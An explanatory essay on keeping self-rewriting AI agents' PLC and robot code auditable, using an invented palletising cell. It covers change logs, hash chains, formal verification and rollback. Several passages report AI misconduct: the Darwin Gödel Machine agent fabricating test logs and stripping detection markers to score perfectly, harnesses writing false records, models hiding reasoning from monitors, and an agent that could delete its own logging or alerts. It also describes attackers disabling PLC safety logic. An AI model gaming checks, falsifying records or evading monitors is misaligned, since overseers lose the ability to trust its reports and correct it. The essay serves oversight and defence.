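The entry for version 418 in the change record might look like this:

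```
Change:          PickBox 418
Parent version:  PickBox 417
Author:          picking agent, under its own account
Difference:      - WaitUntil(Vacuum > FirmGrip);
                 + WaitUntil(Vacuum > FirmGrip OR Waited > 0.4);
Fingerprints:    source 7c1e...a94b, compiled program e203...51fd
Settings:        FirmGrip 0.6 bar, LiftSpeed 0.5 m/s
Evidence:        31 of 500 picks waited over 1 s for vacuum
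                 (picks 88,120 to 88,619)
Tests:           200 simulated picks, test version 12
                 dropped: 0 (parent: 0)
                 average time: 5.0 s (parent: 5.0 s)
                 real picks before activation: none
Approver:        none, accepted automatically
Activated:       12 November 2026, 14:02:17, by online change
```

With the parent version and the exact difference, an engineer can trace any version back to the program the integrator delivered. The settings need their own line because the agent can change `LiftSpeed` without editing the code. The entry names the test version because an engineer can make sense of code fitted to a faulty test only by seeing that test, as with the kitchen robot's 0.85 metres. The identical pick times suggest that the new condition never applied in simulation, since the change was meant to save time and saved none there.

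*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar log entry for every action an AI agent takes. Each entry records the proposed action, the checks on it, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of its code, and who delegated the task. If a person approved the action, the entry also includes the message they saw, which would help show whether they reviewed the action carefully or just clicked to approve it.

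They leave out the model's raw reasoning, because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it. This loses useful information, since the reasons Wang's agent gave helped reveal faults in the harness. A plant could keep a short "stated reason" from the agent, clearly labelled as the agent's own account and separate from the sensor evidence.

### Hashes and append-only storage

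The fingerprints in the entry are cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If an investigator hashes a stored copy of the program and the result matches the log, they can be confident they have the right file, but the hash does not help them understand it.

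Hashes can also protect the log itself. In the method that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes for recording decisions about AI agents' permissions, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

Each log entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose somebody changes the approver of version 418 from "none" to the shift engineer's name. The entry no longer matches its hash, and correcting that hash makes the next entry's hash wrong, so the forger has to recompute every later one. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this in moments. The forgery can then be detected only if a copy of the latest hash is kept where the forger can't reach it, for instance in a daily email to the firm that installed the robot cell.

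Append-only storage makes forgery harder still, because entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added only about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. If the palletising cell ran around the clock and logged all 17,280 picks, that would add less than 9 megabytes a day. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries. Its designers acknowledge that it can't detect an event that nobody logged.

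### Matching the log to the running program

A perfect history of the source code that engineers read is of little use unless the plant can show that the program in the controller was compiled from that code.

On many Rockwell controllers, an attacker could change the compiled program without changing the readable one, so an engineer who connected a laptop and read the program would find nothing wrong. Rockwell Automation's security advisory *Logix Controllers May Allow for Unauthorized Code Injection* (2022) explains that this is possible because the programming software stores the two separately. Newer versions of Rockwell's software can check whether the program in the controller is the one that the engineer downloaded, but the check has to run on a computer that the attacker has not compromised. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, in *Vulnerabilities in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers*,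 treats a mismatch as a sign that hidden code is running.

In the palletising cell, a build server (a computer used only for compiling programs) could compile the source of version 418 and record the hashes of the source and compiled files. It would sign the record digitally so that others could verify where it came from. After the download, a separate computer would read the program back from the controller, hash it and compare the result with the build server's record. It would repeat the comparison after every restart, because an online change may not have reached the start-up copy. The plant should also keep the compiled file, because some compilers insert the date, so recompiling the same source later produces a different file. If the compiled program can't be read back from a controller, the plant has to rely on the vendor's comparison tool.

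Software companies already sign build records with systems such as in-toto and Sigstore. *NovaFabric* (2026) points out that these systems assume a fixed sequence of steps, so they are poorly suited to AI agents, which work unpredictably. Compiling and loading a PLC program is a fixed sequence, so the main difficulty is recording how the agent arrived at its edit.

Attackers have altered PLC programs at American facilities, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and others. At one site, the attackers' program kept the logic that other equipment depended on but overrode instructions that maintained safe operating limits. The attackers also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without warning to operators.

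The agencies advise comparing the running program with "known good logic". This is straightforward if the program seldom changes, but if an agent makes 20 changes a day, almost any comparison with last month's program will show differences, most of them legitimate. If the plant logs a hash of the program with each change, it can compare the running program's hash with the log and investigate if there is no match.

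### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of a change record for a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The developers started with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds of changes. In each round, software picked an earlier version of the agent, which used its own test results to choose and make an improvement. If the new version could still edit code, it went into an archive with a link to the version it came from. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real open-source programs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A reader can use the archive to trace the best version back, edit by edit, to the first agent.

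In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent had sometimes made up a log of successful software tests and later treated the results as real. The researchers used special markers to detect such errors. One version removed the markers, against instructions, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. That version was two changes away from the starting agent, and Sakana AI says the traceable lineage let the team catch this quickly.

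The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agent, but the markers were in code that the agent could edit. The agent could not edit the archive, so the history stored there survived. The recorder and everything it relies on must therefore be outside what the system can edit.

In the palletising cell, this means `PickBox` should not write the vacuum log. If it did, and each entry took a few milliseconds, an agent trying only to save time might delete the logging. A harness that rewarded speed would keep the faster version, and there would be no vacuum reading for the next dropped box. Likewise, the result "0 dropped" should come from the test software, not from the agent's notes.

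Researchers are letting agents edit more of themselves. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a successor system in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements. They kept the evaluation fixed. They also fixed the method for selecting parent agents in the main experiments, but explored automatic improvements to it in a preliminary experiment. Some agents developed their own memory and performance tracking, which may help them improve, but an auditor can't treat these as independent evidence.

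Coding agents that never rewrite themselves also have unreliable records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record of what happened. They then made one harness write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification every time, because nobody had altered the records after it wrote them. Another, unmodified harness left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

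Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the harness, in both directions, revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Panels of three people who carefully read another set of records, without a second record to compare, noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the clean records.

Equipment already in the palletising cell could provide a second record. Some controllers log program changes themselves, and the PLC can record when it sent the pick command and when the robot signalled that the box was clear. If the controller's log contains a program change that is missing from the change record, somebody or something has made an unrecorded edit. For example, a technician may have bypassed the build server by plugging a laptop straight into the controller.

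Approvals need an outside record too. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an invented example in which an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Company policy requires approval through that server, so the email broke the policy. In the cell, an approval should come from a system the agent can't write to and include the hash of the approved program. Otherwise the agent could edit the routine after the engineer approved it.

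Zhao and colleagues also explain why a claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to support. If a plant claims that every change in November passed its tests, one untested change refutes it. To support the claim, the plant must show that the log contains every change made that month. If an hour of the log is missing and no other record covers it, the claim may remain undecided.

### What official guidance asks plants to record

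In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices, including PLCs, that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. It sets no retention periods, which are a matter for legislation.

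CISA and its partners ask operators to keep an inventory of AI components and to log their inputs and outputs. Operators should be able to trace the AI's decisions for forensic analysis, and the logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. If the palletising agent logs in with the controls engineer's account, the controller's log will record the agent's edits as the engineer's. The agencies also want operators to define a known good state so that they know when to restore a system from backup.

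The guidance is less specific about code that changes. It covers AI that actively updates control logic, and recommends safety thresholds or other triggers that bring in a person. But its example of an audit trail is for a system that can only read plant data and recommend maintenance, so logging timestamps, inputs and outputs captures most of what is needed. A plant that followed this example for the palletising agent would know what information the agent received and what edit it produced. The guidance doesn't mention parent versions, test results or the fingerprint of the compiled program, so the plant would have to decide for itself to record them.

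CISA and its partners acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions can be hard to produce, even where regulators require one.

### Complete logs and unreadable code

A complete log keeps the code auditable but doesn't make it easier to understand. At 20 changes a day, the palletising agent makes 7,300 changes a year. If every change is logged perfectly, an outsider can establish which version ran at any moment and what tests it had passed. But an engineer who wants to know how the arm will lift a 15-kilogram box still has to read the current routine and work out how its special cases combine. The log can help by giving the reason for a particular line, but looking up the reasons for forty special cases also takes time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a traceable archive and still warned that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic increasingly hard to interpret.

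Dai and colleagues' results suggest that more complete records need not improve understanding, at least for AI readers. With the harness's record, their three AI models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. Adding the outside record changed those rates by no more than two percentage points, and in another set of runs one model did six points worse with it.

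Too much logging can also make the entries that matter hard to find. A vacuum sensor read 100 times a second produces 8.64 million readings a day, nearly all of them from picks that went well. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched logs for decisions by an agent's safety checks, only 1.3 per cent of the results from a plain text search were relevant, compared with all of the results from a search on named fields. The palletising cell's log should therefore have separate fields for the version, the vacuum at lift-off and the outcome of each pick, so that an investigator can find every weak grip under version 418.

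The cell could keep a short entry for every pick and save the full sensor readings only for the seconds around a drop. It would also need full readings from a random sample of successful picks. Without them, nobody could tell whether a weak vacuum before a drop was unusual or also common in successful picks.

Alerts should also be limited. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and add to their mental load, and a technician who gets an alert for each of the agent's 20 daily changes will probably stop reading them. The plant could send an alert only when a change affects a skill that other routines use or the timing of a signal to the PLC, and leave the rest for the engineer to review. People should set that rule, and the agent should not be able to edit it, because it could then stop the alerts about its own changes.

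## Code review, testing and proof

Version 418 of `PickBox` went live after 200 simulated picks, without a human reader. It changed one line:

```
417:  WaitUntil(Vacuum > FirmGrip);
418:  WaitUntil(Vacuum > FirmGrip OR Waited > 0.4);
```

The plant could have checked this change more strictly before using it. An engineer could have read it, a better simulation could have tested it on softer boxes, and software could have compared it with version 417 or tried to prove that the robot never lifts a box with a weak grip. Any of these checks could have caught the fault, but each can miss other faults.

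### Reading the change

An engineer who knows why the arm waits for vacuum would probably catch the fault within a minute, because the `OR` plainly lets the arm lift a box it isn't holding firmly. A reader can also ask whether the change is worth making. If a worn suction cup caused all the long waits that prompted it, replacing the cup would fix the problem without new code.

A faulty line is easier to miss in the middle of a long change. The best-known measurements of this come from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which analysed 2,500 reviews of human-written code at the network-equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers reported the most defects per line when a change had fewer than about 200 lines, and those who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually reported fewer than average. Cohen's company sold review software. He could also count only the defects that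 reviewers reported, so the larger changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

Recent evidence on AI-written code is more limited. Oertel and colleagues' participants missed about a third of the faults in unfamiliar code. If the engineer misses the same share in the agent's code, and one in ten of the agent's 20 daily changes has a fault, about 20 faulty changes a month would reach the robot. The real figure could be higher, since the participants were looking for faults in short pieces of code, while the engineer has a backlog and may have already approved 19 harmless changes that day.

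Kersting and Benndorf note that researchers studying AI assistants for PLC programming have mostly measured whether the code compiles and passes formal checks. They found no measurements of engineers' mental load, or of which errors people correct, for conversational assistants. A plant that relies on an engineer's approval therefore has to find out for itself how many faults that engineer misses.

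Reviewers also miss faults outside the lines they are reviewing. The one-line difference between versions 417 and 418 doesn't show that the jam-clearing routine calls `PickBox` too, or that the PLC may now get its "box clear" signal earlier.

### Simulated picks

A simulation runs the routine together with the rest of the cell, so it can reveal timing problems that someone reading the routine alone would miss. A clean result is stronger evidence when the simulation includes more picks and when they closely resemble real ones.

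If no box falls in *n* independent picks, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true drop rate is below about 3/*n*. For 200 picks, this limit is 1.5 per cent. An arm with that drop rate would drop about 260 boxes a day at 17,280 picks a day, yet it would pass the 200-pick test about one time in twenty. Ruling out a drop rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 picks without a drop, which a computer can often simulate quickly.

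But simulating more picks of the same rigid boxes would not have caught the problem in version 418. The plant already had better test data in its log, where 6.2 per cent of picks had waited more than a second for vacuum. If the simulation had drawn its grip times from that log, the new time limit would have cut short about 12 of the 200 picks. The test could have counted lifts that began with a weak grip, so it would not have needed a good model of cardboard.

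The plant should keep some recorded picks hidden from the agent. Otherwise the agent may write code that works only on the recordings it has seen, as happened with the kitchen robot. Even then, the simulation covers only situations that somebody has recorded or thought of.

### Model checking an interlock

Model checking checks whether a stated property holds in every state a program can reach. Software called a model checker starts from the program's initial state, tries every combination of inputs, records any new states that result, and repeats this from each of them. It stops when it finds a violation or has no states left to examine.

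Engineers often use it on interlocks. As Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spec2Control*, an interlock connects the states of two devices, so that a high-level alarm stops a pump, for example. In the palletising cell, an interlock should stop the conveyor while the arm is over the end stop:

```
IF PickStarted THEN ArmBusy := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF BoxClear    THEN ArmBusy := FALSE; END_IF;
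RunConveyor := AutoMode AND NOT ArmBusy;
```

The PLC keeps the value of `ArmBusy` from one cycle to the next. Suppose a sensor sets the input `ArmOverStop` whenever the arm is above the end stop. The property to check is that `RunConveyor` and `ArmOverStop` are never true together.

The four inputs (`PickStarted`, `BoxClear`, `AutoMode` and `ArmOverStop`) have 16 possible combinations, and `ArmBusy` has two values, so the model checker has at most 32 cases to examine. It finds a violation in the first cycle after the PLC restarts, when `ArmBusy` has its initial value of false and the conveyor runs while the arm is over the stop. A power cut in the middle of a pick could cause this, but a technician who always parked the arm before a test would never see it.

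The engineer can fix the fault by adding `AND NOT ArmOverStop` to the last line, after which the property holds in all 32 cases. The fix also helps if the agent makes the robot send "box clear" too early, because the conveyor now waits for the sensor as well. But the property covers only the arm. A long box may still hang over the end stop after the arm has left the sensor's range, and the next box can then hit the long box without violating the property.

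Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so checkers for larger programs use formulas that represent many states at once. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, built its own checker for PLC programs and released it internally in 2019 and as open-source software in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). The checker reads PLC languages, so a plant would have to translate a picking routine from the robot maker's language before checking it.

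### Comparing the new version with the old

Model checking needs a written property, and few plants have written down everything a picking routine should do. *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) avoids most of that work by using the old program as the specification. Its software tries to prove that the old and new versions produce the same outputs in every cycle, given the same sequence of inputs. The new version should usually behave differently in some way, so an engineer can state a condition under which the two must still agree.

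Suppose version 418's timer provides an input called `TimeUp`, and `Firm` means that the vacuum exceeds `FirmGrip`. Version 417 waits for `Firm`, and version 418 waits for `Firm OR TimeUp`. The condition is that `Firm` is true whenever `TimeUp` is true. If it holds, the two expressions always have the same value, so the two versions behave identically.

The engineer then has to study only the excluded case, where time is up and the grip is still weak. There, version 417 keeps waiting and version 418 lifts the box. The engineer has to decide whether the arm should lift a box it isn't holding firmly, but doesn't need to reread the rest of the routine. That saves little time on a one-line change, but it could save hours if the agent had reorganised 200 lines of the routine in the same edit.

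The software looks for a relation between the states of the old and new programs, because running both on every possible input sequence would take forever. The relation must hold when both programs start, continue to hold after any cycle in which they get the same inputs, and guarantee that their outputs match. For unchanged parts of the program, the relation can simply be that the variables have equal values. Beckert and colleagues' model checker searches for the relation automatically. Without that search, it could not solve even the smaller of their test problems.

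They tried the method on successive versions of the software for a small demonstration plant where a crane moves workpieces. In one new version, the crane took metal pieces to a stamping machine first, and the proof showed that it handled other pieces as before. Another version replaced three position switches with a sensor that measured the crane's angle. The engineers specified that each switch corresponded to a five-degree range, such as 90 to 95 degrees, and the verification software proved that the crane still behaved the same way.

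The comparisons also revealed mistakes. In four places, added code delayed the plant's response by one 4-millisecond cycle per workpiece, a delay that ordinary testing had not caught. One earlier version was missing a safety fix, so the crane could try to grab a workpiece while still moving.

The proofs took from 4 seconds to 155 hours on a modest 2015 computer. The same problem could take 15 minutes on one attempt and 155 hours on another, because the model checker makes some random choices. If the palletising agent makes 20 changes every 24 hours, a new one arrives every 72 minutes on average, so the plant would need a rule for comparisons that don't finish in time, and the safe rule is to reject the change.

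Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025) have since worked on a faster method, described in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*. It checks whether everything the old program can do has an exact counterpart in the new one, which may also do more. They tested it on 80 programs from an open-source library and report nearly four times the performance of an existing tool, verifAPS. The method handles only whole numbers and yes-or-no values, so an engineer would have to convert the vacuum readings first.

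A successful comparison leaves old faults in place. If version 417 already dropped wet boxes, version 418 can match it and drop them too. The proof may also rest on assumptions about the machinery. In one of Beckert and colleagues' cases, the software could prove that two programs matched once it had a model of the crane that ruled out impossible readings, such as those showing the crane in two positions at once. The proof no longer applies if a broken sensor produces such readings.

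The conditions on these proofs also accumulate with each new version. If version 418 matches 417 when every grip is firm in time, and version 419 matches 418 when every box weighs less than 12 kilograms, then 419 is known to match 417 only when both conditions hold. After forty such changes, the proofs might cover few of the boxes on the conveyor. An engineer can limit this by regularly comparing the current version with the one the integrator delivered. The engineer should also read each condition carefully, especially if the agent wrote it, because a condition can exclude the boxes that the new version drops.

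### SemaPLC

If an engineer approves a 2-second time limit and the agent then cuts it to 0.4 seconds, the approval and test results no longer apply to the code the robot runs.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, built a harness around an agent that writes PLC code for an existing project. The agent reviews its code against a checklist written by developers, compiles it, and runs a test copy with inputs it chooses. The harness accepts a claimed pass only if the log of tool use confirms it. Any edit, however small, cancels every earlier result, so nobody has to trust the agent's view of what the edit affects. At the end, the harness checks that the delivered file's hash matches that of the file last compiled. The agent gets at most two repair attempts per check, and if it runs out, the harness marks the task as incomplete.

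Tu and colleagues tested the harness with seven AI models. On 117 small programming tasks, a finished program passed if PLCverif could confirm at least 80 per cent of its required properties. The average pass rate was 72.6 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the best rival system. On 65 larger tasks set in existing projects, they compared the programs' outputs with those of a hidden reference program. The average score was 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the best rival.

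They also added the checks one at a time with a single model. Its score on the larger tasks rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 when compilation was added, and 54.1 when test runs were added too. Even with all three checks, 24 per cent of the output comparisons found wrong values, mostly in scenarios where a sensor reading was outside its normal limits. The weak grip in version 418 is a fault of this kind, since it appears only when a measurement is unusual.

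Version 418 would also have been difficult to check formally because it used a timer. In a separate count, PLCverif and its model-checking software returned a verdict on about three-quarters of the properties of programs without timers or decimal numbers. For 32 programs with a common type of timer, they returned no verdict on any of the 174 properties. A plant could treat "no verdict" as a failure, as Tu and colleagues did, but it would then reject many correct changes.

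The harness makes it practical to repeat the automatic checks after each edit. A project task typically took about six minutes, including writing the code, so 20 a day would need about two hours of computer time. It is harder for the engineer to reread the code each time. The cancellation rule applies only to edits. If the supplier switches to softer cardboard, the code and its hash stay the same and the old test results remain valid in the harness, although the routine may now drop boxes.

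### PLCWorld

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its benchmark with a fault much like the one in version 418. A program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If gripping takes longer than that, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so a check of the program's text could easily miss the fault.

Their test connects each program to a simulated plant. After every PLC cycle, the simulation moves the devices and workpieces according to the program's outputs, then calculates the sensor readings for the next cycle. The researchers turn 100 tasks into 473 cases by varying details such as response times and starting positions. They judge whether the plant completes the task and, separately, whether it breaks a safety rule. To test the judging, they wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the benchmark detected every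 one.

Without checking tools, the AI model GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of both the easy and the medium cases but only 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues found that even among programs that had passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs, 37 per cent of cases ended in failure or a safety violation. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which Wang used for the kitchen robot's later rounds, so newer models may do better.

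Adding more checks did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues adapted SemaPLC and three other systems that generate and verify code, and ran them all on GPT-5.5. On medium-difficulty tasks that involve moving workpieces, SemaPLC succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the model alone. On hard ones, the figures were 10 and 29 per cent. The original systems might score differently, because the tests used adapted versions with limited budgets. Still, SemaPLC's gains over its rivals in Tu and colleagues' tests did not carry over to this harder setting.

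A program can pass a formal check and still be useless if the properties it is checked against contain the same mistake. A system called Agents4PLC wrote both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiving device and the properties the program had to satisfy. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the first device let go. The program passed the formal check, but in the simulated plant the receiver could confirm only after the release, so the handover never happened.

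Kim and colleagues did not compare the simulated plant's responses with measurements from real equipment, and the simulation does not model contact forces or bending materials. It would catch version 418 if somebody had included slow grips among the test conditions, but it could not predict slow grips from the properties of the cardboard.

### AI reviewers and explanations

A plant could also have an AI model read every change. It wouldn't get tired by the twentieth change, and it could point the engineer to the `OR` in version 418 or list the routines that call `PickBox`. But a model reviewing its own code may repeat the original misunderstanding, much as the properties did in the handover task.

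The agent's explanation can also be incomplete. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that training a model not to write down problematic reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning while continuing the problematic behaviour, although earlier studies disagreed about whether training makes a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. In the palletising cell, an agent might explain that it added the time limit to shorten long waits. That would be true, but it would leave out that the simulated boxes were always gripped in time, so the new limit was certain to pass.

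Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could weaken it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name, the blogger Zvi writes that the model can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, although it then does worse on hard tasks. An agent's admission that it took a shortcut is therefore much stronger evidence that it did so than its silence is evidence that it did not.

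An AI reviewer is more useful when engineers ask it for claims they can test. For version 418, the reviewer might predict that the arm will lift after 0.4 seconds if the vacuum has reached only 0.3 bar. The engineer can run that case in the simulator and check for the fault without having to trust the reviewer. A report of no problems is harder to test, but the plant could estimate how reliable such reports are by inserting known faults into some changes and counting how many the reviewer finds.

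### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

Until recently, formal proof was too expensive for most software makers. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. AI has changed this quickly. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents supervised mainly by one person produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs within a few weeks.

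According to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, startups and laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI hope to use AI to verify the world's software in hours or days, when experts working by hand would need years. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that have already proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

A program that changes daily needs its proof redone daily. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) warns that small changes can break existing proofs in ways that take a long time to track down. Ochem, who works for the proof-tool vendor AdaCore, had put off updating one of his own proofs for years because it would have taken several days, and then gave the job to an AI agent. If agents can do this reliably, a plant could require a new proof for each of its 20 daily changes.

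The engineer would then read the properties instead of the code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents this as a way to keep human work constant as the code grows, because people define correctness once and machines check every result against that definition. In the palletising cell, one property could apply to every future version of `PickBox`.

Somebody still has to choose that property well. One reasonable choice is that the arm never lifts a box with less than 0.6 bar of suction, which version 417 satisfies and version 418 doesn't. Another is that every pick that starts also finishes. Version 418 satisfies this one, but version 417 fails it because a leaking suction cup can leave the arm waiting forever. A plant that proved only the second property would have a valid proof in favour of version 418, even though that version drops boxes.

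A better property would require that within five seconds the arm either lifts the box with a firm grip or stops and calls a technician. It should also define a firm grip with a number, `Vacuum > 0.6`. If it uses `Vacuum > FirmGrip` instead, the agent can lower `FirmGrip` from 0.6 to 0.2 bar and the proof will still hold.

Specifying what to prove is easier in mathematics than in a factory, where no single line can state what the software should do. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Metz points out that people must first specify how software should behave, and that even verified software can behave unexpectedly in use because its designers can't anticipate everything.

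Properties can also contain mistakes. Tu and colleagues used 117 small tasks from an earlier benchmark. Before they did, PLC engineers and later reviewers revised 53 of the tasks. They found wrong constants, contradictions, and properties that any program would satisfy. A checker would have accepted any program tested against one of those empty properties, and only a person who understood what the machine was supposed to do could have seen that the proof was worthless.

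## Rollback and what it cannot undo

Some faulty changes will pass every check, so a plant also needs rollback, the ability to return a machine to an earlier version of its software. Rollback suits machines that rewrite themselves because nobody has to understand the new code first. An engineer who is 18,000 lines behind in reading it can still load last month's program. But somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and the plant needs an older version it has good reason to trust.

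### What a restorable version contains

Reloading `PickBox` 417 restores the text of one routine. The arm's behaviour also depends on settings, other programs and the hardware.

| Part of the version | Example in the palletising cell | Risk if it stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `PickBox` | The fault remains |
| Settings | `FirmGrip`, `LiftSpeed` | Old code runs with limits that the agent has since lowered |
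| Network weights | The file behind `GripModel` | Old code receives grip points meant for the new routine |
| Software it calls | Camera software, PLC program | Signals and measurements no longer match |
| Agent's memory | Notes on what it has tried | The agent builds on conclusions it drew from the faulty version |
| Calibration | Length of the suction cup | Usually none, because it should match today's hardware |

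An old grasping program may fail if the format of the robot's memory has changed since the program was saved, so Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a "compatible versioned bundle" instead of a single saved file.

Calibration is the exception because it describes the physical machine. If a technician has fitted a longer suction cup since version 417, restoring the old cup length setting would drive the arm into the box. Luo and colleagues give the example of a replaced gripper, which can make an old force limit wrong while the general strategy of letting go, backing off and trying again still works. Each saved version should therefore include a note of the hardware it ran on.

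*RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves most of these parts. A neural network controls the robot, and a coding agent writes repairs for tasks the network fails. Successful repairs become code skills and training data for the network. When the agent refines a skill, a library stores the new revision and keeps the earlier ones. After each round, the researchers save the accepted code, the agent's memory, the network weights and a list of the training data. The previous version stays in use unless the new one succeeds more often on the same development tasks. Over eight rounds, the network's success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 11.0 to 84.1 per cent.

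One experiment shows how a bad update can escape notice. Training normally penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Without this penalty, the network did just as well on the benchmark, at 84.3 per cent, but its success rate on the original tasks was 72.0 per cent instead of 92.5. Anyone who tested only the benchmark would have had no reason to restore a saved version.

### Switching programs on a running machine

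A PLC can change programs without stopping because there is a gap between its cycles. The new program loads into memory while the old one runs, and the controller switches to it when the current cycle ends. Siemens says engineers can load changed blocks on its newer controllers without affecting the values the program has already stored. Each block has spare memory for variables that engineers add later.

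An online change can cause problems if it has to move existing variables in memory. Some programs use pointers, which store the memory address of a variable. CODESYS warns that pointers keep their old contents after an online change, so the program should set them again in every cycle. Beckhoff's *Command Online Change* describes a dialog that warns of major shifts in memory and lets the engineer cancel. A plant that lets software start a rollback automatically has to decide in advance how to handle that warning.

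Restoring the old program between control cycles is safe for the computer's memory, but the arm may be in mid-air. With a 10-millisecond cycle, each five-second pick contains about 500 gaps between cycles. Suppose the arm has placed seven of the twelve boxes in a layer. If the restored program starts counting from zero, the arm will try to put the next box where the first one already stands. If the program starts as though the gripper were empty, it may switch off the vacuum and drop the box. If the arm is halfway to the pallet, it may also move toward its first position along a path that nobody has checked, perhaps through the stack.

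*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), a paper on drones, states the general problem formally. A function must map every state the old controller could be in to a starting state for the new one. After the switch, the new controller must not get stuck or block events outside its control, which in the palletising cell would include the arrival of a box. The system must also satisfy either the old requirements or the new ones at every moment.

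Sometimes the new program has no matching state. *On Formalisms for Dynamic Reconfiguration of Dependable Systems* (2014) uses the example of an office that changes how it processes orders. An order halfway through the old procedure may not correspond to any stage of the new one, so orders accepted before the change finish under the old procedure and later orders follow the new one. The cell could likewise finish a pallet with one version and start the next with another. This works well for an upgrade, but in a rollback it would mean finishing the pallet with the faulty version. If that version damages boxes, a person may have to clear the half-built pallet by hand.

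A rollback may require restoring older software on both the cell's robot controller and its PLC. In *Towards Safe Dynamic Updates of Distributed Embedded Applications in Factory Automation*, Telschig and Knapp point out that synchronising several controllers takes longer than common control deadlines allow, so they cannot all be updated safely at once unless production stops. They propose software that checks an update plan before carrying it out, but they leave the plant operator responsible for the effect on the physical process.

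The OPC Foundation's *B.3.2 Factory Automation example*, part of a communication standard for industrial equipment, describes a slower procedure. Staff transfer the new software in advance, wait for the end of a shift or an empty queue, stop the production line's software, and put the robots and PLCs into a state where they can accept the update.

The more changes a rollback reverses, the more likely it is to need a stop, because one of them may require a full download, as replacing one type of timer with another does in CODESYS.

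A power cut can also reverse a rollback. If an engineer restores the old version only by online change and the start-up copy still contains the faulty one, the fault returns when the controller restarts.

### A fault noticed on day 6

In this invented example, the palletising cell handles boxes of glass jars. On day 0 the agent makes the arm press the suction cup 8 millimetres into each box instead of 3, because the cup then seals faster. The arm drops fewer boxes, so the change passes its tests. On day 6 a customer reports cracked jars. By then the agent has made 120 further changes, including these four:

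| Day | Change | Does it rely on the deeper press? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `LiftSpeed` rises from 0.5 to 0.7 metres a second, because grips are firmer | Yes |
| 3 | `CupLength` rises by 10 millimetres, because a technician has fitted a longer cup | No |
| 4 | The arm checks the vacuum twice on wet cartons | No |
| 5 | The robot sends "box clear" earlier, because lifts are faster | Yes, through the faster lift |

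Restoring the version from before day 0 removes the deeper press and everything built on it, as well as the check for wet cartons. If the engineer restores the old cup length too, the arm will move 10 millimetres too low and press 13 millimetres into each box, which is worse than the fault.

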